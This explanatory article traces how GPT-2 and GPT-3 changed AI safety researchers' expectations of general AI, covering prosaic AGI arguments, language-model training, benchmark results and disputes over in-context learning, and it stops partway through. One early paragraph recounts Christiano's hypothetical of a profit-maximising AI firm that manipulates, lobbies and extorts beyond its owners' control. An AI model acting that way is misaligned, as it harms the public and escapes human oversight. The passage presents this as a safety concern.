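# How GPT-2 and GPT-3 changed safety researchers' expectations of general AI

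## What researchers expected before 2019, and what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. The AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. By the end of 2021, many of them had come to think, because of these two models, that scaling up existing methods might lead to general AI (AGI), which means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

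Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and the risks of AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, came to the argument with years of theoretical work on how a highly capable AI could go wrong. OpenAI built the models and employed some of the safety researchers who argued over them.

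### The agent that maximises a number

Before 2019 the usual way to think about a dangerous general AI was as an agent that makes some number as large as it can. In decision theory the number is expected utility. A utility function U gives a value to every possible outcome o, and the agent picks the action a for which this sum over outcomes is greatest:

Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

In reinforcement learning, a method of machine learning, a program acts and receives a score, called a reward. Training adjusts the program so that the kinds of action that earned high scores become more frequent. A program trained this way need not be *trying* to get reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later granted this, saying that the training implies only that the program does get a lot of reward in situations like the ones it trained on.

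The trouble comes from whatever the number leaves out. Christiano gave the example of a company run by a reinforcement learning system to maximize profit. It would sell cheaper widgets, but it would also lobby, manipulate and extort wherever that raised profits, because nothing in the profit figure counts against doing so. As long as the system is weak, its owners and the law can keep it in bounds, and society gets the widgets. He worried about what happens once such companies are much more powerful than their owners or the law.

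MIRI's researchers thought it dangerous to build a powerful system without understanding why it works, so they put theory first. In a MIRI research agenda, Taylor (2016) set out eight areas of work with two aims. The first was value specification, or writing down what people want in a form that a machine can pursue. The second was error tolerance, or limiting the damage when the programmers get something wrong. A solution had to work for systems far more capable than any that then existed, and it could not depend on the system failing to discover some fact, such as the existence of a safeguard, or failing to think of some strategy.

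Other researchers hoped that a machine could learn the reward from people. In slides from January that year, Christiano (2017) called producing the reward function the key challenge and sketched a way to build it up in stages. An expert first trains a weak agent by letting it imitate the expert, giving it feedback, or having it infer the expert's goals from the expert's behaviour. The expert and agent then work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions than the expert would reach alone. Those decisions can be used to train a stronger agent, and the cycle repeats. He listed many problems still to solve.

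### Christiano's case for "prosaic" AGI

Christiano had already argued that the field should prepare for something less exotic. He wrote the essay in November 2016, before he finished his doctorate in learning theory; he then went to OpenAI, where, as Filan (2021) recounts in introducing him on a podcast, he eventually ran the team working on the alignment of language models. Christiano (2018), in *Iterated Amplification*, put the essay before Alignment Forum readers. To *align* an AI is to get it to pursue what people want of it. The argument goes like this:

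1. People might build AGI without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano called this prosaic AGI and put its chance above 10%. His main evidence was the previous thirty years, in which learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that require an understanding of how to think.
2. Nobody would know how to align it. A programmer in 2016 could write reinforcement learning code that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and enough fiddling. For an agent that pursues human values there was no such code, nor even an obvious first experiment.
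3. Building the thing would not close that gap. Prosaic AGI by definition turns up no surprises about intelligence, so researchers with one in front of them might work several times faster and still lack the idea they needed.
4. Caution would be fragile. Everyone might agree to deploy only handicapped systems that people can control, but whoever skimped on the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very powerful systems could overtake everybody else.
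5. Alignment researchers should therefore make prosaic AGI their largest focus, and start at once.

One objection to starting alignment work immediately was that nobody yet knew how the AI would be built. Christiano answered with an example in which the right approach depends on which of several designs wins out, and the most likely design has a one-in-four chance. A researcher who bets on that design does useful work a quarter of the time, so knowing the winner in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of four. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if AI came within fifteen years than if it came later, and prosaic AGI is much more likely if AI comes that early. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI in ten to twenty years, or between late 2026 and late 2036.

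Christiano offered these numbers as guesses. He supported the first by arguing that a hypothetical forecaster in 1990 could easily have put 10 to 20% on the same cluster of methods, which is easier to believe with hindsight. His claim that building prosaic AGI would teach people little about aligning it is shakier. He based it largely on the definition of prosaic AGI, which cannot settle whether experiments on partly capable systems would suggest new ideas about alignment.

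Some at MIRI rejected the plan because they thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that people would be in deep trouble if they built AGI before they understood intelligence much better. Christiano replied that anyone who says a problem cannot be solved has to rule out every possible solution, just as anyone who says a computer system is secure has to rule out every possible attack, and that no existing argument came close to that standard. He added that strong evidence that the problem was hopeless would also be valuable, because it might persuade AI developers to coordinate or change course. His reply works well against someone who is certain the problem can't be solved, but less well against a MIRI researcher who merely thinks the odds are poor.

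Part of the disagreement between Paul Christiano and MIRI came from differences in temperament and goals. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he leans towards optimism because many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. He also had a less demanding goal than MIRI, which wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when building them.

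Christiano expected superhuman prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to surpass human performance. He and MIRI disagreed about whether known methods would suffice, but both had a score-maximising agent in mind. OpenAI instead trained GPT-2 to predict text, without giving it a score to pursue in any environment.

### How a language model works

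A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's method for GPT-2 starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and merges pieces that often occur side by side until the vocabulary reaches 50,257 tokens. Common words are usually a single token, while rare words are split into several. The model can take any string as input, including typos and computer code.

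Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens that might come next, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, start from this formula, where s₁ to sₙ are the tokens:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

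Training tries to make the training text as probable as possible. Since a product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to handle, programmers take the logarithm of each factor, change the sign and average. The result is the loss, which training pushes down:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

If "The cat sat down" is four tokens, a half-trained model might give "The" a probability of 0.10 at the start of a text, "cat" 0.02 after "The", "sat" 0.20 after "The cat", and "down" 0.25 after "The cat sat". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 3.91, 1.61 and 1.39. The loss is their average, 2.30. Raising e to that power gives the model's perplexity, 10, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

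A training step now nudges the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, also called weights) in the direction that lowers the loss. If "cat" rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and the other three stay the same, the loss falls to 2.13 and the perplexity to about 8.4. The probabilities after "The" must still add up to one, so "cat" gains only what "dog" and the other candidates lose, and the model cannot improve by rating everything as likely.

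Almost any writing can serve as training data without anyone labeling it, because the text contains the right answer at every position. L doesn't measure whether a text is true, useful, or kind, except so far as those qualities help to predict the next token.

To generate text, a program uses the model to compute the probabilities of the next token, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. For its published GPT-2 samples, OpenAI drew only from the most likely tokens at each step.

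### Three models of nearly the same design

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described GPT, the first model in the series, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* in June 2018. They trained it to predict unlabelled text and then trained it further on each language task they cared about. GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ from it mostly in scale.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Layers | Longest input | Training text |
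|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | 12 | 512 tokens | more than 7,000 unpublished books |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,024 tokens | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 96 | 2,048 tokens | 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages |

The parameter count rose about thirteenfold from GPT to GPT-2 and more than a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse, releasing a much smaller version first and a 345-million-parameter version in May 2019.

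GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are all transformers, neural networks in which each layer uses an operation called attention to let every position in the text draw on the positions before it. Between GPT and GPT-2, the engineers moved one normalisation step, added another, changed how they set the starting weights, and enlarged the vocabulary and the input length. Brown, Mann and colleagues kept the GPT-2 architecture for GPT-3, except that they restricted attention in alternate layers to nearby tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

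On LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), who had used GPT-2 a great deal, was rather annoyed by GPT-3. The writer called it "just a bigger GPT-2" and considered the new number in its name misleading, since by 2020 everyone knew that bigger transformers did better. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from GPT-3's similarity to GPT-2, because OpenAI had predicted that scaling up the same architecture would bring more general abilities and had now checked that prediction.

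GPT-2 and GPT-3 had the same design, but GPT-3 was also trained on far more text and for longer, so comparing the two doesn't show that size made the difference. Comparing the models within each paper is cleaner. Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same collection of web pages, and Brown and colleagues trained eight, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens.

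### Prompts and fine-tuning

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the model may continue with "Paris".

A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples. For instance, to get a summary from GPT-2, researchers put "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read", internet shorthand that introduces a summary) after an article and treated what the model wrote next as the summary. nostalgebraist thought such tricks were goofy and that no one would want to do the job that way in practice, but liked them as a demonstration.

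A few-shot prompt includes some examples, such as questions about the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania with their answers, followed by a question about the capital of Brazil. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, about as many as fitted into 2,048 tokens. They call a prompt with a single example one-shot, and they use the term in-context learning for any improvement that comes from the prompt alone, without changing the model's weights.

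Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, for example, and the model could then write reviews for a given star rating and product category. Fine-tuning for a typical language benchmark takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning, partly because collecting a new dataset for every task is expensive. They also worried that a large model trained on a narrow dataset would learn accidental features that happen to predict the right answers, and so look more capable than it was. They noted that people usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples to do a new task.

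A model's measured ability depends heavily on how it is prompted. With the same weights, GPT-3 correctly answered 14.4% of the factual questions in WebQuestions when given only an instruction, and 41.5% when given examples in the prompt.

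## How GPT-2 made text prediction look like a route to general ability

In early 2019 most language software did one job. A team that wanted a translator trained a system on thousands of translated sentences, and a team that wanted summaries started again with example summaries. With GPT-2, Radford and colleagues tested whether a program trained only to predict text would learn many such jobs, since people already demonstrate them in what they write.

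### From one objective to many tasks

The argument begins by treating a task as estimating a probability. A translation system estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible French sentence given the English one. A general system must also take the task into account, so it estimates p(output | input, task). The task, input and output can all be written as one string of text, such as "translate to french" followed by an English sentence and its French version.

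Call the three parts t, x and y. A language model that trains on the string has to predict all of it, and its loss splits into three terms:

−log p(t, x, y) = −log p(t) − log p(x | t) − log p(y | t, x)

The last term is the loss that an ordinary translation system minimizes in training. Averaged over many strings, each term is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so a model that minimizes the total also minimizes the last term. A perfect predictor of such strings would therefore translate as well as any system that learned translation from the same examples.

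No real model reaches the minimum loss. A model can lower its total loss by predicting English better while its French barely improves. Radford and colleagues accepted that the argument therefore depends on how close training comes to the minimum in practice. In their early experiments, large enough models did learn tasks from strings like these, though much more slowly than systems trained on the task directly.

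Web pages are messier than these strings, but they also contain demonstrations of tasks. Radford and colleagues found a passage in which a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says he prefers the French "parfum". A model that has learned that a French translation often follows "in French" will predict "parfum" better than one that hasn't. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to recognise and carry out the tasks in its training text, because doing so improves its predictions.

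The same reasoning applies to facts. When asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, GPT-2 gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 83.4%, for a loss of about 0.18. A model that knew nothing about the book might give the right answer 1%, for a loss of 4.61. Averaged over a page of 500 tokens, knowing the author lowers the loss by less than 0.01, whereas good grammar helps at nearly every token. This probably partly explains why GPT-2's grammar was so much better than its knowledge of facts.

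### GPT-2's scores without training on the tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 karma (Reddit's tally of votes) as a simple sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After cleaning, 45 million links yielded 40 gigabytes of text. Radford and colleagues left out Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it. They then ran the trained model on standard tests without changing its weights.

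| Task | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | People: 89 |
| Summarising news articles | 21.40 | Three random sentences from the article: 20.98. Its first three sentences: 31.55 |
| Translating French to English | 11.5 | Best system that learned without paired translations: 33.5 |
| Translating English to French | 5 | Swapping words one by one with a bilingual word list: slightly better |
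| Answering factual questions | 4.1% correct | Systems that search documents for the answer: 30 to 50% |

The scores in the first four rows run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's wording overlaps with text that people wrote.

GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, all trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But Radford and colleagues found that it often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries looked like summaries but got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash, and they scored barely better than random sentences from the article.

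Two of the weak results are better evidence for the theory than the strong one. The summary score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers removed the "TL;DR:" cue from the end of the article, so GPT-2 had learned from ordinary writing what usually follows those letters. The French scores surprised Radford and colleagues because they had filtered out non-English pages. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the training data, about 1/500 of what similar translation research normally used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5, so it had learned something about translation without being trained to translate.

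On factual questions GPT-2 was, in the researchers' words, "much, much, worse" than systems that look things up. The questions were hard enough that Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, got only 14 right out of 100. GPT-2 did better when it was more confident, and got 63.1% right among the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Some of its confident answers were still wrong. It named California as the largest US state by land mass, and Janet Yellen, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as the person who appoints the chair. Both are names that tend to appear near the words in those questions.

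Radford and colleagues called all of these results zero-shot. But their prompts for translation and factual questions included example pairs, so those two tests were few-shot in the terminology introduced with GPT-3.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-2 had memorised the tests. On average, 3.2% of the eight-token sequences in common language-modelling test sets also appeared in GPT-2's training text, compared with 5.9% that appeared in the test sets' own training data. Copying seems to have raised the scores slightly, but not enough to explain them.

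Radford and colleagues described GPT-2 as far from usable for practical purposes. Anyone who saw it as a route to general ability was relying on the trend across the four model sizes they trained. On factual questions, the smallest model did no better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the question type, which scores about 1%. The largest answered 4.1% correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest, and still had room to improve on its own training text. Four sizes are few to extrapolate from, and 4.1% is low, but larger models did better on most of the tests.

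### Fluent prose as evidence

In February 2019, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued that GPT-2 was a step toward general intelligence, on the view that intelligence is largely a matter of prediction. *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (Alexander, 2019) gives the example of a brain that keeps hearing a chirping noise. The brain can predict the noise better once it has the concept "bird", which also helps it predict whether there is a winged animal nearby and whether the chirping will stop if someone shoots an arrow at the bird. Alexander thought people finish the sentence "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" in the same way. On this account, a system that is only trying to predict ends up with a detailed model of the world. He granted that it would be an exaggeration to say that the brain does nothing but predict.

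Alexander also thought GPT-2's stories read like dreams because it works the way a dreaming brain does. He judged that a brain running at 5% capacity was about as good as the best AI of 2019.

His argument explains why a predictor might form concepts, but it is a weaker guide to which concepts a predictor of text will form. The listener in his example can shoot the arrow and hear what happens, while GPT-2 cannot act and observe the result during training. It has only what people wrote about birds, and people seldom write down what everyone knows.

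Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) focused more on the readers. When she skimmed OpenAI's published samples, they all looked normal. When she concentrated, she found unicorns with one horn in one sentence and four in the next, a morning on which the day turned to dusk, and a sample of John F. Kennedy's brain that came from his chest. The passage about GPT-2 that Alexander quoted also failed her closer reading, because its second sentence is presented as a restatement of the first but isn't one. She concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, against "humans on autopilot".

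Constantin drew on the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people often talk by putting together words that tend to go together, with little grasp of the subject. She added that the job applicants she had interviewed all struck her as bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to a person's reasoning, and an even poorer guide to a machine's. She thought machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally could not yet do deliberate reasoning.

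Her evidence was her own impressions, and OpenAI had picked the samples. Some readers replied that they can usually tell from casual conversation how clever someone is. Her observation about skimming is harder to dismiss, because anyone could check it against the samples. She also reported that some acquaintances found nothing wrong in them even when she asked them to look for flaws.

nostalgebraist, the LessWrong writer whom GPT-3 later annoyed, took the fluency itself as the discovery. Around 2001, computer programs could barely model the English past tense, and researchers argued about what sort of machinery even that required. GPT-2 handled grammar, idiom and style together. After nostalgebraist fine-tuned it on some Vladimir Nabokov novels, it produced passages that the writer thought would be good coming from Nabokov.

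The essay responded to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written in September 2019 that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) has no direct way of handling compositionality, or building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-2 has compositionality, whether or not anyone can see it in the design, or a machine can write well without it, in which case linguists have learned something they did not expect. Corey Washington, a former linguist, admitted in a recorded conversation that before seeing the GPT-2 results he would have said "no way in hell" to the method.

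A commenter objected that the kind of text GPT-2 produces mostly doesn't need compositionality. GPT-2 could not reliably produce the number of legs a dog has, since people rarely write that down. nostalgebraist conceded that a model that handles only words, and never the things they refer to, does not capture how words mean things. But that would be true of any language model, whatever its design, so it could not be a defect specific to deep learning.

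The dilemma is sound, but it concerns language rather than how far GPT-2 had come toward general AI, and nostalgebraist professed not to care about AI. In a review of the essay about a year later, the writer still believed that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about linguistics and that participants in the old debates were ignoring it, but no longer thought the transformer design was specially suited to language. Two OpenAI papers on scaling from 2020 had made it more plausible that an older kind of network would behave like GPT-2 if it had much more data and computing power, and had shown that transformers also did well on images, video and mathematics. The writer also withdrew the suggestion that modern networks were what Marcus had wanted in 2001. The writer now attributed GPT-2's fluency to its scale instead of its design, and this explanation matters more for predicting what a larger model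 would do.

### Marcus and Mitchell on prediction without understanding

Marcus set out his case in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in January 2020. He praised GPT-2's grammar, its ability to stick to a topic and its tolerance of typos. He then gave it openings to complete that need a grasp of the situation:

- *Trophies.* Someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. GPT-2 gave the total as five.
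- *Cookies.* Someone has four plates and puts one cookie on each. GPT-2 gave the total as 24.
- *Mykonos.* Someone grew up on Mykonos, a Greek island, and speaks a language fluently. GPT-2 chose Creole, although it had correctly chosen Greek for someone from Athens.

The answers also changed from run to run. When prompted for the language a man from Delphi most likely spoke, GPT-2 gave Greek in one run, Latin in another and "Coptic Arabic" in a third, although the prompt included the fact that Delphi is in Greece. Marcus measured GPT-2's accuracy at about 20.6% on a small benchmark of his own. He compared GPT-2 to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that matched keywords, and thought the main difference was GPT-2's larger database.

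Marcus was arguing against Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the researchers behind GPT-2. Sutskever had told *The New Yorker* that a machine with enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly understand sentences they could not have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day. This shows that a listener can understand without predicting well, but it does not refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction requires understanding.

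Marcus's trophy example is a stronger objection. A system that keeps track of the trophies will predict the next word better than one that only knows a number is coming, so by Sutskever's reasoning, training should teach a model to keep track. Training had not reliably done so in GPT-2, even at 1.5 billion parameters. Perfect prediction may well require understanding, but no machine predicts perfectly, and GPT-2 had become a very good predictor with rather little understanding.

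The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had made a similar case two months earlier. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), she tried a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the full size. It generated the claim that boiling water turns into iced water. OpenAI had listed "world modeling failures" among the model's weaknesses, meaning that it sometimes describes impossible events. Mitchell thought this was too generous and wrote that GPT-2 "has no world models whatsoever".

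Mitchell's best evidence came from Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the solver has to say who "they" are. GPT-2 can answer by comparing how probable the sentence is with "the lions" in place of the pronoun and with "the zebras". Radford and colleagues had reported that it solved 70.70% of 273 such puzzles, a record at the time, where guessing gets about 50%. But "lions" probably appears near "predators" more often than "zebras" does, so a program can solve this puzzle by counting how often words appear together. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI wrote new puzzles that avoided such giveaways, and Mitchell reported that GPT-2's score fell to 51% on these.

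A controlled comparison like this is stronger evidence than a list of odd completions. The 70% score could no longer count as evidence of common sense, though the new puzzles may also have been harder in other ways. The comparison does not prove that GPT-2 had no world model. Mitchell wrote that it is difficult to determine what a network with more than a billion weights has learned.

She also considered whether more layers and more data alone might let a computer converse as well as the one in *Star Trek*, with no understanding needed, and said she would bet against it. Chatbots built on GPT-2's successors now hold long conversations on most subjects, but their makers also gave them a good deal of training beyond text prediction, so the bet as she framed it is hard to settle.

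### The same prompts on GPT-3

In June 2022 Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave GPT-3 the exact prompts that Marcus had reported GPT-2 failing. He also tried a similar problem for each, in case OpenAI had patched in the published examples, and found no sign that it had. GPT-3 correctly counted three trophies and four cookies. It still failed a story in which someone leaves their keys at a pub on an army base and goes home, placing the keys in the person's purse. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, Alexander counted between five and seven right. He took this as evidence that bigger models fix the mistakes that critics find in smaller ones.

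Marcus replied in his newsletter, and Alexander quoted the reply at length in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away, which he had described in 2020 as the lack of any reliable way to follow who did what to whom, where and when.

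The rerun counts against part of what Marcus wrote in 2020. He had called GPT-2 a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, but the same approach with more parameters and data then solved most of his examples. GPT-4 later solved 15 problems from Marcus that GPT-3 had failed.

A later model's better score on Marcus's prompts is weak evidence about the underlying problem. There were only nine prompts, and Marcus had chosen them because GPT-2 failed them, so almost any change to the model would improve the score. To find out whether the model had improved more generally, someone would have to write new problems without looking at either model's answers and compare how often each model fails, as the Allen Institute's researchers had done for GPT-2 with pronouns.

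## In-context learning in GPT-3 and the dispute over whether it was learning

Brown and colleagues' main claim was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. If it really learned new tasks this way, then scaling up text prediction had produced something close to the general ability that lets people do jobs nobody trained them for. If the examples only helped it recognize tasks from its training text, the result was much weaker evidence that scaling leads to general AI. Brown and colleagues therefore wanted problems that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen, and they invented some of their own.

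### What the examples added

For each test, Brown and colleagues drew the worked examples at random, usually from the test's own training questions. On multiple-choice tests, they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. They ran the tests with many examples, one example and no examples on all eight sizes of model.

| GPT-3's score on | No examples | One example | Many examples |
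|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 (50 examples) |
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 (64) |
| Pronoun puzzles written to avoid giveaways | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 (50) |
| SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 (32) |
| Translating French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 (64) |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 (100) |
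| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 (100) |

The French scores measure overlap with human translations, the SuperGLUE scores are averages, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

Some of these scores were striking for a model that nobody had trained on the tasks. On trivia, GPT-3 with examples beat every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up. The pronoun puzzles came from the Allen Institute, and GPT-2 had scored 51% on them. The gain in French is harder to attribute to the model's size, because OpenAI had filtered languages other than English out of GPT-2's training text but included them in GPT-3's, where they made up about 7% of the words.

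In most rows, the first example helped far more than the dozens that followed. On SuperGLUE, the first example added 10.7 points and the next 31 added 4.3.

Accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning from the prompt, although they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

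The LAMBADA test measures how well a model can supply the last word of a passage. A language model can't tell that the passage ends there, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. The GPT-3 researchers rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put completed examples in the prompt, from which GPT-3 could infer that the answer was a single word. Its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, compared with a previous record of 68.0%. The smallest GPT-3 model did about 20 points worse with the examples than without them.

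The researchers also asked GPT-3 to write news articles. When the prompt held only a plausible opening sentence, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies. After the researchers put three real articles in the prompt, it reliably produced short news stories. About 80 Americans then tried to tell these from human-written articles and were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 could presumably already write in the style of a newspaper, so the three articles only indicated that the researchers wanted a newspaper article.

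A model could also score well on a test by memorising it. The researchers had tried to delete test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much. They instead removed every suspect question from each test and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. Most scores changed little, so memorisation probably does not explain the results. But a model that has memorised none of the questions can still have seen thousands like them.

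### Sums, scrambled words and invented words

To test GPT-3 on something closer to a new task, Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions and 98.9% of the two-digit subtractions. On three-digit numbers it scored 80.2% for addition and 94.2% for subtraction. It scored about 25% on four-digit numbers and 9 or 10% on five-digit numbers. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time.

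GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers to the arithmetic problems it was tested on. The researchers searched its training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a one, as children's mistakes do.

But GPT-3's accuracy fell too steeply with the length of the numbers to be explained by occasional slips in the school method. If it had worked digit by digit, with the same independent chance of error on each, 80% accuracy on three-digit problems would imply about 93% per digit and about 69% on five-digit problems. It scored only 9 or 10% on those. One possible cause is that the model splits numbers into tokens that may not line up with the digits.

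For the word puzzles, the researchers distorted each of 10,000 common words in several ways and asked GPT-3 for the original. With 100 examples, it restored 67.2% of words that had a random symbol or space between every two letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and 37.9% of words whose letters had been rotated, as in "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". It almost never restored a reversed word. These puzzles are hard for a language model because it processes text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, and has no direct access to the letters inside them. One LessWrong reader was baffled that GPT-3 could do any of this, since its online training text seemed unlikely to include enough scrambled words to link them all to their originals.

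Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 does seem to learn these word-unscrambling tasks from the prompt, because it could hardly do any of them without examples and the tasks are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The prompts they printed weaken that inference. For both inserted symbols and reversed words, the prompt told the model to unscramble the letters into a word but didn't specify the kind of scrambling. The low scores without examples may therefore reflect a vague instruction as much as a missing skill.

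They also made up words, gave GPT-3 a definition of each, and asked it to use the word in a sentence. They wrote the first sentence themselves as an example, about a small furry animal called a "whatpu", and GPT-3 wrote the other five. The definition of doing a "farduddle" was jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 described a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". The definition of "screeg" was to swing a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote of people who "screeghed at each other" and then went out for ice cream. The researchers judged all five uses correct or at least plausible, and had not discarded any attempts.

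nostalgebraist thought this experiment more remarkable than most of the others in the paper. Developmental linguists study children in much the same way, and earlier language software had found it difficult. He could not see why OpenAI had run it so few times and on only one size of model, when it had measured some forty duller tasks thoroughly. He counted six successes out of six, but one of those sentences was the researchers' own. Five successes are too few to show much. A model that used new words properly only 60% of the time would still get five in a row about 8% of the time.

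### Tasks on which examples did not help

On some tasks, GPT-3 stayed close to chance. In one SuperGLUE test, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "outfitter" in a sentence about a safari and another about buying boots. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, where guessing gives 50%. Several rewordings of the prompt did not help, although a LessWrong commenter later reported that a better prompt had closed half the gap to fine-tuned models.

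In another test, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives 33%, and all the smaller models scored about the same. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the test's three rounds. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. They suspected that this was partly because it reads only from left to right and cannot reread the first piece after seeing the second. They had also noticed informally that it did poorly on questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

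These failures count against the idea that GPT-3 had a general ability to learn from examples. A person who knows English needs only one or two examples to understand the "outfitter" question, but GPT-3 was given 32 and answered as though it had seen none. It evidently knew the various meanings of many words, since it could translate them, but the examples did not enable it to use that knowledge here, whatever they did on other tasks.

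Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned tasks from scratch or recognised tasks from its training. They described a spectrum between the two and thought different tasks probably fell at different points on it. Translation had to come from training, since 64 sentences are too few to learn French from. Unscrambling words and using invented words looked most like new learning. They added that it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch either.

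### nostalgebraist's case that examples only locate a task

In late May 2020, days after the paper came out, nostalgebraist posted *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* on LessWrong. He had expected a claim about learning from examples to come with many graphs of scores against the number of examples, but he found only two. The graph for the symbol-removing puzzle impressed him more but didn't change his view of the paper. The graph for SuperGLUE looked nearly flat to him after the first example.

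He thought arithmetic was a particularly bad test of learning. He assumed that GPT-3 was really working the problems out, and saw two ways it might be doing so. It might have picked up ordinary arithmetic from the many sums in its training text, or it might have a general ability to work out the rules of any formal system, including arithmetic, from examples. In the first case, the examples in the prompt could only show that the prompt was about arithmetic. One or two would be enough for that, and he asked what a fiftieth example could add. The general ability would have astonished him in a language model, and he doubted that OpenAI believed it had found it.

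His guess was that the researchers had two things in mind, knowing how to do a task and knowing that it is the task at hand. Training supplies the skill, and the examples locate it. In the notation of probabilities, where the sum runs over the tasks the model has already learned:

p(answer | examples) = Σ p(task | examples) × p(answer | task)

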